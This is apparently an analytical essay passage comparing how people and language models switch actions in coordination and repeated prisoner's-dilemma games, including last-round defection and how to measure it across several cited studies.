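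Changing how the prompt displays earlier rounds would test the explanation directly, but Lorè and colleagues didn't try it. If the habit is real, it might also account for some of the effect of messages, because an agent that sends messages writes a sentence between one letter and the next. That interruption might weaken the habit whatever the sentence says.

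## Switching in groups of people and groups of models

Lorè and colleagues found models that switched far more often than they had reason to, but the study had no human players for comparison. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares models with people in a game where all the players want the same outcome.

### Group Binary Search

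In Group Binary Search, each player submits a whole number from 0 to 50 in every round, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target between 51 and 100. Players can't see one another's numbers. After each round they all get the same feedback, which is either directional ("too high") or numerical ("too high by 12"). The game ends when the sum matches the target or after 15 rounds.

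The human data come from an earlier study, Roberts and Goldstone's *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (2011), which ran the game with 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. Each group played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of feedback. Maini and colleagues ran 18 sessions with models, matching the group sizes and the targets. They call groups of 2 or 3 players small, 4 to 7 medium and 10 to 17 large, and only four of the 18 groups were large.

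The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024 or 2025. Most of them played the games twice, once answering directly and once after reasoning step by step.

The game is a useful test of switching because the players share one goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that switches from cooperating to defecting may be trying to exploit its partner or punish it. In this game, nobody can gain at another player's expense, and nobody can retaliate against a particular player, because the others' numbers are hidden. A player that changes its number must be trying to correct the sum, offsetting what it expects others to do, or changing for no good reason.

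### Who keeps the same number

In the human groups, fewer players changed their number as the game neared its end, especially in the medium and large groups. Groups of models often started with nearly every agent changing its number, and they usually ended with a much higher share of agents switching than the human groups did.

These switching rates need a different baseline from those in two-action games, where players who choose independently each round switch at most half the time. A player who picked one of the 51 numbers at random each round would switch about 98 per cent of the time, so a rate near 100 per cent is not evidence of alternation. A move from 25 to 26 also counts the same as a move from 25 to 50.

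People and models differ most clearly in the share of players who never changed their number during a game. In games with numerical feedback, this share averaged 0.04 in small human groups, 0.12 in medium ones and 0.19 in large ones. No model condition had any such players. The increase with human group size is more striking because large groups took about 11 rounds on average, while a player in a two-round game has to repeat a number only once to count.

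In informal interviews after the experiment, many members of large groups told Roberts and Goldstone that they had stopped reacting near the target because they expected someone else to react. Large groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted also reached the target sooner, though this correlation comes from only four groups. Both findings suggest that at least some of the students who never changed their number were helping their group and had not simply lost interest.

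### How a group overshoots

Suppose three players each submit 20 and the target is 72. The feedback is "too low by 12", and each player corrects the whole error alone:

| Round | Each player's number | Sum | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | Too low by 12 |
| 2 | 32 | 96 | Too high by 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | Too low by 48 |
| 4 | 50 (the maximum) | 150 | Too high by 78 |

Every player moves in the right direction every time, but the group gets further from the target. If each had added 4 in round 2, or if one had added 12 while the others added nothing, the sum would have been exactly 72.

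In general, if each of n players corrects a fraction f of the error, then

next error = (1 − nf) × current error

In the table, n is 3 and f is 1, so the error doubles and changes sign until the players hit the upper limit of 50.

Maini and colleagues measured this reaction by fitting a line to the change in a group's sum after each error. A slope of −1 means the group corrects the error exactly, which corresponds to nf = 1. The average slope was −0.767 for people and −1.386 for models. At these slopes, a group of people would leave about 23 per cent of the error uncorrected, while a group of models would overcorrect by about 39 per cent.

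A group can still reach the target after an overshoot of that size. An error of 30 would shrink to about 12, then 4 and then 2, changing sign each time. Some cases were much worse than the average. Llama 3.3 had a slope of −1.87 in medium groups when it reasoned first, so each correction left an error 87 per cent as large on the other side of the target. At that rate, an error of 30 would still be about 4 after 14 corrections, and Llama solved only one of its 25 numerical games in this condition.

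A small slope is not enough for success either. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly in large groups, reacted less strongly than people did, with a slope of −0.517 against −0.663, but it solved only one of 20 numerical games, while people solved ten. The slope is an average over many rounds, so a group that corrects by twice the error half the time and ignores it otherwise also has a slope of −1.

### How much switching a group needs

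When a group is one step from the target, neither constant switching nor constant staying works. Two players each submit 30, the target is 61, and the feedback is "too low by 1". If both add 1, the sum is 62. If both then subtract 1, the sum returns to 60, and this can repeat until the game ends. If neither moves, the sum stays at 60, so they reach 61 only if exactly one of them adds 1.

Suppose each of n players moves by 1 in the right direction with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one moves is

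nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

| Each player's chance of moving | Success with 2 players | Success with 10 players |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best value of q is 1/n, so players in larger groups should switch less often when they are this close. Roberts and Goldstone found that a smaller share of people changed their numbers in large groups than in small ones.

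Some of the models' failures look like this two-player trap. In small groups that mixed different models, 86 per cent of numerical games failed, and the failed games missed the target by only 1.47 on average. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, simulated identical players who followed a simple search rule in the same game. Their total generally swung between too high and too low, and they succeeded only when the target was divisible by the number of players. Identical players always submit equal numbers, so they can't produce any other sum.

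One remedy is to make the agents differ. Riedl gave each agent in groups of ten its own name, occupation and personality. This raised the share of games solved from 60 to 75 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51 to 71 per cent for Qwen3, but GPT-4.1 did not clearly improve. The groups of mixed models show that differences alone are not enough, because agents also have to use them to complement one another. To encourage this, Maini and colleagues told agents to develop a consistent role and to react less if others seemed to overreact, but most of the models they tested this way took longer to reach the target.

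Instructions can also change the switching rate without improving coordination. Qwen3 tended to get stuck in endless reasoning, so Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it was re-evaluating more than once. That instruction could explain a low switching rate in those games.

Success rates are a better guide than switching to how well the groups did. These are the shares of numerical games solved, with the models reasoning step by step:

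| Players | Small groups | Medium groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100% | 72% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 4% | 5% |

In medium groups, both DeepSeek models solved more games than people did (20 and 18 out of 25, against 16), although none of their agents ever kept one number throughout a game. The lead is small, but it suggests that frequent switching does not always ruin coordination.

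Comparisons in directional games are less reliable because the two papers report different human results. For small groups, Roberts and Goldstone report an average of 6.78 rounds, while Maini and colleagues report 9.29. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, took 7.60 rounds, which is slower than the first human average but faster than the second.

Players can also make a group more stable by taking smaller steps. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players who moved by the same amount each round until the feedback flipped between "too high" and "too low", and then reduced their steps. These groups needed 10.29 rounds on average, close to the 10.51 that people needed, while simulated players who chose their step at random each round needed 13.63. A switching rate doesn't capture this improvement, because a move of 1 and a move of 20 each count as one switch.

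### Training a model to keep its number

Maini and colleagues then trained a model to switch less. They took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged those that kept the previous number:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Keeps the number and gives a coherent reason for keeping it | 1 |
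| Keeps the number but confuses it with the group's total | 0 |
| Keeps the number with no reason, an incoherent one or one that calls for a change | −0.25 |
| Changes the number, for whatever reason | 0 |

The check on reasons stops the model from earning the reward by repeating its number without explanation. Keeping a number for a bad reason scores lower than changing it. But the judge's instructions listed examples of acceptable reasons, such as avoiding overcorrection or expecting other players to adjust, and a model can learn to give these reasons whether or not they fit the game. The reward also didn't depend on whether the group reached its target.

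Before training, the model almost never kept its number, and by the end it almost always did. Groups using versions from the middle of training often solved the most games, in the fewest rounds. Each version played only 15 games with numerical feedback, so the exact best point is uncertain, but the arithmetic of the last step also implies a peak in the middle. One player can have good reason to stay because others may adjust, but if every player stays for that reason, the group can succeed only if its first guesses happen to add up to the target. Roberts and Goldstone had warned of the same deadlock among people.

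The experiment shows that training can change a model's switching rate, and that lowering the rate helps only up to a point. A better reward would depend on the group's result or on how well the players' moves fit together. According to Indiana University's *LLMs and Episodic memory*, the researchers are now designing training that rewards adaptability and complementary roles as well as stability.

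### Switching of inferred intentions

A player who changes its number in every round of Group Binary Search may have the same aim throughout. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure changes of aim instead of action. They used 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public-goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pool. The pool grows and is shared equally, so contributions help the group but cost the contributor.

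They first sorted players by the shape of their contributions over time. For each of the resulting groups, they then fitted a statistical model which assumes that a player holds one of two hidden intentions in each round, to cooperate or to defect. From a player's contributions and those of the others, the model estimates the probability of each intention. Hausladen and colleagues call a group of players "switchers" if it meets three conditions:

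- Stickiness, the correlation between the estimated intention in one round and the next, is below 0.15.
- The transition rate, the estimated chance of moving from one intention to the other between rounds, is above 0.35.
- Volatility, the share of rounds in which the estimated probability crosses one half, is above 0.25.

By this definition, 628 of the players, or 21.4 per cent, were switchers.

Counting actions and inferring intentions can give opposite results. Take three players with 10 tokens a round, and suppose for simplicity that a contribution above 5 always reveals a cooperative intention:

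| Contributions over ten rounds | Changes of action | Changes of intention |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 10, 9 and so on | 9/9 | 0/9 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| 10 for five rounds, then 0 for five | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The first player has the highest possible switching rate and never stops cooperating. Conversely, the real model's estimate of a player's intention can change while the player's own contribution stays the same, because the model also uses the other players' contributions.

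The three conditions don't distinguish between all kinds of switching either. A player who alternated perfectly between full cooperation and full defection would meet all three, with a stickiness of −1. The actual switchers had a stickiness near zero and transition rates of 39 to 48 per cent, close to what coin tosses would produce. Hausladen and colleagues interpret them as people who actively experiment with strategies, but random or confused play could produce similar choices. The switchers were also a poorly defined group in the ten-round games. On a scale from −1 to 1 measuring how well players fit their own group compared with the nearest other one, they averaged 0.00, while steady free riders averaged 0.47.

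Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in seven-round games, 34 per cent in ten-round games, 10 per cent in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people settle on a strategy when they have more time. But different people played each length of game, and all the seven-round games came from one study with groups of 10 to 100, so group size could explain part of the decline.

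Hausladen and colleagues advise patience with a partner who defects, since a switcher will often return to cooperation on its own. This advice doesn't depend on their interpretation of the switcher's intentions. A partner who tosses a coin each round will also cooperate again soon, so in either case it is a mistake to treat the first defection as a settled policy.

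## How people play when the last round is known

When people know which round is the last, many switch only once, from cooperation to defection, shortly before the end. Experiments by economists show that this pattern develops with practice, so any comparison between a model's last round and a person's should take practice into account.

### The same game, 25 times over

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students knew the number of rounds. Each student played only against the other five members of a group of six, meeting each of them every five games, but believed that they would never face the same anonymous opponent in more than one game. They played for real money, with T at 145 pfennigs, R at 60, P at 10 and S at −50. For every choice,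 they wrote down their reasons and what they expected the opponent to do.

Selten and Stoecker call a game an end-effect play if it meets three conditions:

- Both players cooperate for at least four rounds in a row.
- In the next round, at least one of them defects.
- Both defect in every round after that.

A game in which both players cooperate to the end also counts as an end-effect play, so the share of end-effect plays is not the same as the share of games with a defection at the end.

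In the first game, 3 of the 18 pairs played this way. By game 13, 16 pairs did, and over the last five games the share was 99 per cent. The students first had to learn to cooperate, and only then discovered the advantage of stopping before their opponent did.

Selten and Stoecker also wanted to know when each student had planned to defect. The moves show the planned round if the student defected first or in the same round as the opponent. If the opponent defected first, the moves show only that the student had planned to defect later or not at all. This happened in 198 of 621 cases. Selten and Stoecker determined the planned round from the students' written reasons in 84 of these cases and estimated it from the students' expectations and earlier play in the other 114. They recorded a value of 11 for a student who never planned to defect.

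The average planned round moved earlier in all six groups:

| Group | Game 13 | Game 25 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| II | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| III | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| IV | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| V | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| VI | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| All | 9.2 | 7.4 |

The averages include only end-effect plays, so some of the decline could have come from changes in which students they included. But in groups III to VI, the averages included every pair in all 13 of these games and still fell by more than a round.

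Selten and Stoecker proposed a simple learning rule to explain the shift. A student whose opponent defected earlier, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round sooner in the next game. A student who defected first may wait one round longer next time, because the opponent might have gone on cooperating. Only 21 of 585 cases showed students moving in a direction that the rule excludes.

Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear. In one of their calculations for a large population, they varied the chance that a player starts defecting one round earlier after an opponent has defected first. When that chance was 26.4 per cent, nearly everyone ended up starting to defect in one of the last three rounds, but at 26.5 per cent nearly everyone started in one of the first three. Because such a small difference can change the long-run outcome, 25 games are too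 few to determine it.

### Later with practice, or earlier?

Another well-known experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller also had people play a series of ten-round games. In two of their conditions, the average round of first defection rose with practice from below 2 to above 5.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to reconcile such results by pooling the raw data from five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, with 340 people and games of 2 to 10 rounds. Average cooperation rose with practice in ten-round games and fell in two- and four-round games. Cooperation in the last round fell in 9 of the 11 combinations of payoffs and length.

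These experiments differed in many other ways, so Embrey and colleagues ran a new one with 212 students. Each student played 20 or 30 games with changing partners, always with the same payoffs and number of rounds. Mutual cooperation earned 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, T was 63 and S was 22. In the difficult version, where defection was more tempting and cooperation riskier, T was 87 and S was 5. These are the cooperation rates:

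| Payoffs and length | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

In the later games, first-round cooperation ranged from about 20 to 88 per cent, but last-round cooperation was 3 or 4 per cent in every condition, so last-round play alone could not distinguish the most cooperative condition from the least.

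The two middle rows have similar first-round rates, although one game is twice as long as the other. Embrey and colleagues had chosen the payoffs to test for this. They assumed that a player starts by choosing between grim trigger and always defect, and calculated how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger for the two to earn the same. For a game of H rounds, that probability is

(P − S) ÷ [(H − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)]

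It is 100 per cent for the difficult four-round game, 41 per cent for both middle rows and 19 per cent for the easy eight-round game. The match between the middle rows suggests that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from cooperating, rather than because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds, which is a common explanation.

### Threshold strategies

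By the end of each experiment, most people played what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy. The player picks a round and cooperates until that round arrives or either player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Threshold strategies include always defect, where the threshold is round 1, and grim trigger, where it is after the last round.

The best reply to a threshold strategy is to defect one round earlier. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the partner plans to defect in round 10. A player who also waits until round 10 earns 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 points, while a player who starts defecting in round 9 earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. Once partners expect that, it becomes better to start in round 8. These are the steps of backward induction, but people take them from one game to the next, as they learn what others do.

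In the new experiment, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 60 per cent in the first game to 85 per cent in the last. In the earlier experiments, it rose from 52 to 79 per cent. Before people settled on such a strategy, they often defected once and then returned to cooperation, which distorts the average round of first defection. Here are two invented games by the same player:

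| Game | Actions | First defection | First lasting defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the series | CDCCCCDD | Round 2 | Round 7 |
| Late in the series | CCCCCDDD | Round 6 | Round 6 |

The first defection comes four rounds later in the second game, as if the player had become more cooperative. But the player gives up on cooperation for good one round sooner. The last column is the round of first lasting defection:

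first lasting defection = (last round in which the player cooperates) + 1

By this measure, defection moved earlier in all four conditions. In the easy eight-round game, the average round of first defection was 5.3 in both halves of the experiment, because fewer games broke down at the start in the second half but those that survived broke down sooner. Andreoni and Miller's data show a similar pattern, so their result does not contradict Selten and Stoecker's.

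In the easy eight-round game, the round in which initial cooperation most often broke down slowly moved earlier, by one round for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate longer series of games. In the simulated easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent even after long practice, although by game 1,000 cooperation was down to 20 per cent in round 4 and 1 per cent in round 8. In the other three conditions, overall cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game were given the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in under 50 games. The payoffs therefore mattered more than differences in how the students learned.

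Unravelling may also stop before it reaches the first round. Embrey and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players initially began defecting earlier in the games as they gained experience, but cooperation mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players consistently refused to defect first, even though this cost them money.

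### Why a self-interested player may cooperate

Learning explains why defection spreads to earlier rounds, but not why self-interested players would cooperate at all. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the partner can be enough to make them cooperate. In their main model, one player thinks there is some chance that the other can play only tit-for-tat.

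Take a ten-round game with the usual payoffs, in which Anna thinks that Ben may be a tit-for-tat player. As a worst case, suppose that he otherwise defects in every round. Her points from two plans are:

| Anna's plan | Ben plays tit-for-tat | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until Ben defects, or until round 10 | 32 | 9 |
| Defect in every round | 14 | 10 |

If Anna thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other player is using tit-for-tat, the first plan earns her 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.3 points on average and the second earns her 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.4. Cooperating gains her 18 points if the other player is using tit-for-tat and loses her one point otherwise, so it is the better plan whenever the chance is above 1 in 19.

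A self-interested Ben also has a reason to cooperate. If he defects when tit-for-tat would not, Anna learns that he is self-interested, and both of them defect from then on. Defecting in round 3 earns him 5 points and then 1 point in each of the seven remaining rounds, 12 in total. If he imitates tit-for-tat through round 9, and Anna cooperates that long too, he earns 7 × 3 = 21 points and at least 1 more in round 10. He therefore imitates tit-for-tat. Because both kinds of Ben now cooperate, Anna learns nothing from his cooperation and remains unsure which kind he is.

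The argument weakens near the end. Suppose Anna expects a self-interested Ben to defect in round 10. If she defects in round 9, she earns 30 points whether he is self-interested or plays tit-for-tat. If she waits until round 10, she earns 32 if he plays tit-for-tat and 28 if he is self-interested, so waiting is better only if she thinks he is more likely to play tit-for-tat.

The players' best strategies in the last rounds are very complex, so Kreps and colleagues do not work them out in full. Instead, they prove an upper limit on the number of rounds with any defection. This limit depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game, and they acknowledge that it is loose. With the usual payoffs and a 10 per cent doubt, their proof guarantees Ben's imitation of tit-for-tat only while more than 62 rounds remain, so it guarantees nothing about a ten-round game.

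Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory by sometimes pairing people with a computer that played tit-for-tat. As the theory predicts, people cooperated more when the chance of meeting the computer was 50 per cent than when it was 0.1 per cent. But Selten and Stoecker object that such theories predict the mature pattern from the first game, whereas their students took many games to learn it. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Cox and three co-authors in which one player could see how the other had behaved in earlier games. The theory implies that this should have reduced cooperation by removing much of the doubt it depends on, but cooperation rose. Reputation is probably part of the explanation, alongside learning.

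### Players who value cooperation for itself

Three of Selten and Stoecker's students always planned to cooperate through the last round, and their written reasons show that they did so on principle. Such a player values mutual cooperation beyond the points it earns. If defecting on a cooperating partner feels as bad as losing 3 points, then defecting is worth 5 − 3 = 2 points to the player. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, so the player does better to cooperate even in round 10 if the partner cooperates too.

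If the partner may defect, the choice depends on how likely that is. Let x be the chance that the partner cooperates in round 10. Cooperation is worth 3x to this player, and defection is worth 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x. Cooperation is better only if x is above one half. A player who prefers mutual cooperation will therefore still defect in the last round if the partner seems likely to defect.

Practised players can realistically expect their partners to defect in the last round. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found that people generally predicted their partners' choices accurately. In the later games of Embrey and colleagues' experiment, only 3.6 per cent of last-round choices were cooperative, so a player with accurate beliefs would have expected defection whatever their own values. Selten and Stoecker argue that people who defect at the end must care more about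 money than about cooperation, but that does not follow if they defected only to protect themselves. However, two experiments that Embrey and colleagues cite tried to separate these motives and found that people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons.

### Reading the end of a game

A final-round drop of zero can come from very different players:

| Actions | Final-round drop | First defection | First lasting defection |
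|---|---|---|---|
| CCCCCCCCCC | 0 | None (11) | None (11) |
| CCCCCCCCCD | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| CCCCCCDDDD | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| DDDDDDDDDD | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CCCDCCCCCD | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| CDCDCDCDCD | 1 | 2 | 10 |

In game 25 of Selten and Stoecker's group I, the average round in which players planned to start defecting was 5.5, with so little variation that everyone must have planned to defect from round 5 or 6. No one would have cooperated in round 9 or round 10, so the drop in cooperation between those rounds was zero. If this drop shrinks over a series of games, it can therefore mean that defection is spreading to earlier rounds.

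The round of first lasting defection separates the first, third and fourth players in the table, but it can be misleading. The last player only alternates, as many of Lorè and colleagues' models did, and happens to finish on a defection. Selten and Stoecker's requirement of four rounds of mutual cooperation would exclude that game. The measure also depends on the partner. If the partner defects in round 7 and the agent defects from round 8 on, the agent's first lasting defection is in round 8, but the agent might have cooperated to the end with someone else. Researchers should therefore report who defected first, and treat the agent's own plan as unknown if the partner did.

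The number of games players have already played matters as much as the choice of measure. In the first game of Embrey and colleagues' experiment, 14 to 26 per cent of the students cooperated in the last round, depending on the condition. In games 16 to 30, only 3 to 4 per cent did. Affonso puts the typical human level at 10 to 20 per cent, which is closer to the first game than to the later ones. A model that cooperated in 15 per cent of its last rounds would be cooperating about as often as beginners but far more often than practised players. Beginners are the fairer comparison if the model's prompt contains only the current game, because the model cannot then learn from its earlier games. Its training data may still have included material about the prisoner's dilemma, though, which few beginners have read about.

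Last-round defection is weak evidence of bad faith, because standard theory predicts it for any self-interested player, and a player who would rather cooperate may still defect out of caution.

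## Final-round behaviour of 25 language models

Nearly all practised human players defect in a last round they know is coming, but language models vary much more. Affonso reports round-by-round figures for nine of the 25 models in the study, and those models' last-round cooperation rates range from 0 to 59 per cent.

The prompt stated the current round and the total number of rounds, so every model was told when it was in round 10 of 10. The sample prompt in the paper gives no goal, such as earning the most points, so cooperating at the end did not violate an instruction. The endgame figures combine ten "cooperation games". Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include public-goods games and the Diner's Dilemma.

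Nine models, including the most expensive ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played only against programmed partners, once for each combination of game and partner. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another and copies of themselves, five times per combination. The 13 programs for the prisoner's dilemma include one that always defects, one that chooses by coin toss and two versions of tit-for-tat that open with a defection.

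### The score and the three types

Affonso's score has the opposite sign to the final-round drop, so a negative number means more defection at the end:

endgame effect = (cooperation rate in round 10) − (cooperation rate in round 9)

The study sorts models into three types:

- Terminal cooperators cooperate in more than 50 per cent of their tenth rounds.
- Strategic exploiters cooperate in more than 50 per cent of their ninth rounds and less than 10 per cent of their tenth rounds.
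- Unconditional defectors cooperate in less than 20 per cent of games in every round.

Affonso describes the types as depending on the size and sign of the endgame effect, but the cut-offs are mostly based on the level of cooperation rather than the change in it. A model whose cooperation rate fell from 95 to 51 per cent would still count as a terminal cooperator.

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Endgame effect | Type by the cut-offs |
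|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | +1.4 | Terminal cooperator |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | −8.4 | Terminal cooperator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 0.0 | Terminal cooperator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | −28.8 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | −54.1 | Strategic exploiter |
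| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | −30.4 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | −45.6 | None |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | −0.8 | Unconditional defector |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | −4.6 | Unconditional defector |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54 per cent of games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of its 61 tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in at most 2.7 per cent of games in any round. Affonso suggests that the models that cooperate in the final round value cooperation for itself, while the exploiters build a reputation and then take advantage of it, as in the theory by Kreps and colleagues.

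### Partners that had already defected

The 57 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is an average over all its partners, including the one that always defects. A defection against that partner in round 10 is ordinary retaliation, unrelated to the game ending. The early rounds show how large the effect of retaliation can be. All four Claude models in the table cooperated in every first round but in only 67 to 71 per cent of second rounds, when most of the game still lay ahead. Retaliation against partners that opened with a defection would explain the fall.

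Affonso also reports how each model responded to its partner's previous move. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. If x is the share of partners that cooperated in the round before, these responses give

expected cooperation rate = 0.928x + 0.045(1 − x)

If 59 per cent of the partners had cooperated in round 9, for example, the formula would give about 57 per cent for round 10, which is the rate Opus 4.6 actually had. The model would then have reached that rate by treating the last round like any other. The published tables do not give the true share for round 9, so this example shows only that the result can be explained without special endgame behaviour.

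The same calculation for the other models shows which results could have arisen this way. Each entry is the share of partners that must have cooperated in the round before for the model's usual responses to produce its actual rate:

| Model | Share needed in round 8, to explain round 9 | Share needed in round 9, to explain round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
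| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | Impossible |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | Impossible |

Little or no change in the partners' behaviour between the two rounds would be needed to explain the rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. To explain Sonnet 4.5's rate, more than a third of its partners would have had to switch to defection at once, although none of the programs has a rule about the last round. Even defection by every partner would not quite account for the two Gemini models' rates of zero. The Gemini models and GPT-4.1 changed their own play in round 10, and Sonnet 4.5 almost certainly did too. Pooling therefore makes the 57 per cent figure hard to interpret, but it does little to weaken the evidence from the rates of zero.

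The remedy is to count only the games in which the partner was still cooperating:

last-round cooperation with a cooperator = (games in which the partner cooperated in round 9 and the model in round 10) ÷ (games in which the partner cooperated in round 9)

If 59 per cent of Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in round 9, the model cooperated with about 93 per cent of those partners in the final round. Its partners cooperated 72 per cent of the time over rounds 1 to 9. If that was also their rate in round 9, and the model responded to defectors as usual, the figure is about 77 per cent. Either way, the model probably cooperated in the final round with most partners that had just cooperated, and the pooled figure understates how often it did so.

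Pooling also makes a model's type depend on its opponents. Tit-for-tat has no values and simply copies its partner's previous move, regardless of when the game ends. If 59 per cent of its partners cooperated in round 9, it would cooperate in 59 per cent of tenth rounds and count as a terminal cooperator. If 40 per cent of them cooperated, it would fit none of the three types.

Comparisons of overall cooperation have the same problem. From round 2 on, Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and Opus 4.6 in 68 per cent, and Affonso suggests that more capable Claude models are more cooperative. But Haiku also played against other language models, and its partners cooperated only half the time. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.1 per cent after its partner defected. At those rates, if its partners had cooperated as often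 as Opus 4.6's did, Haiku would have cooperated in 51 per cent of rounds, and the gap would shrink from 31 points to 17. This correction is rough, because Haiku's defections will have provoked some of its partners' defections.

### Cooperation for its own sake

The evidence that some models value cooperation comes partly from their written reasoning, where the terminal cooperators mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Affonso concedes that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. They might also reciprocate from habit and ignore the round number, which would produce the same moves.

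Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated just after a defection, so it does not value cooperation with everyone. A preference for mutual cooperation fits its behaviour better. As in the human experiments, a player with that preference still defects if it expects its partner to defect.

The published endgame rates combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and separating them would allow a sharper test. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points in every version, but defecting on a cooperator earns 4, 5, 6 or 7, so a model that cooperates with a cooperating partner in the last round gives up between 1 and 4 points. Suppose a model values mutual cooperation as much as an extra 2.5 points. If it expects its partner to cooperate, it should cooperate in the two versions where doing so gives up 1 or 2 points and defect in the other two. A model would play all four versions alike if it only copied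 its partner's last move or if it put cooperation above any number of points, but a model with an intermediate preference would play some versions differently from others.

The two Sonnet models show why last-round behaviour should not be inferred from reciprocity. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 88.7 per cent of rounds after cooperation and Sonnet 4.6 in 91.7 per cent, but their cooperation rates in round 10 were 32 and 59 per cent. The paper's summary gives a last-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent for Anthropic's leading models, which fits three of the four.

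The scores don't fully support Affonso's labels for reciprocity. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger because they cooperated after fewer than 3 per cent of their partners' defections. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either, so it would also be a grudge-holder by the same cut-offs. To find a grudge, researchers have to check whether the model resumes cooperating after its partner does. GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1.5 per cent after defection, which also meets the cut-offs for a grudge-holder, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

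Defection in the last round also lowers the reciprocity score. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 77.5 per cent of the rounds that followed its partner's cooperation, but this includes round 10, when it never cooperated. If half its partners had cooperated in round 9, its rate for rounds 2 to 9 would be about 85 per cent. Some of the apparent gap in reciprocity between Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models therefore arises because the reciprocity score counts final-round defection again.

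### Models with little left to lose

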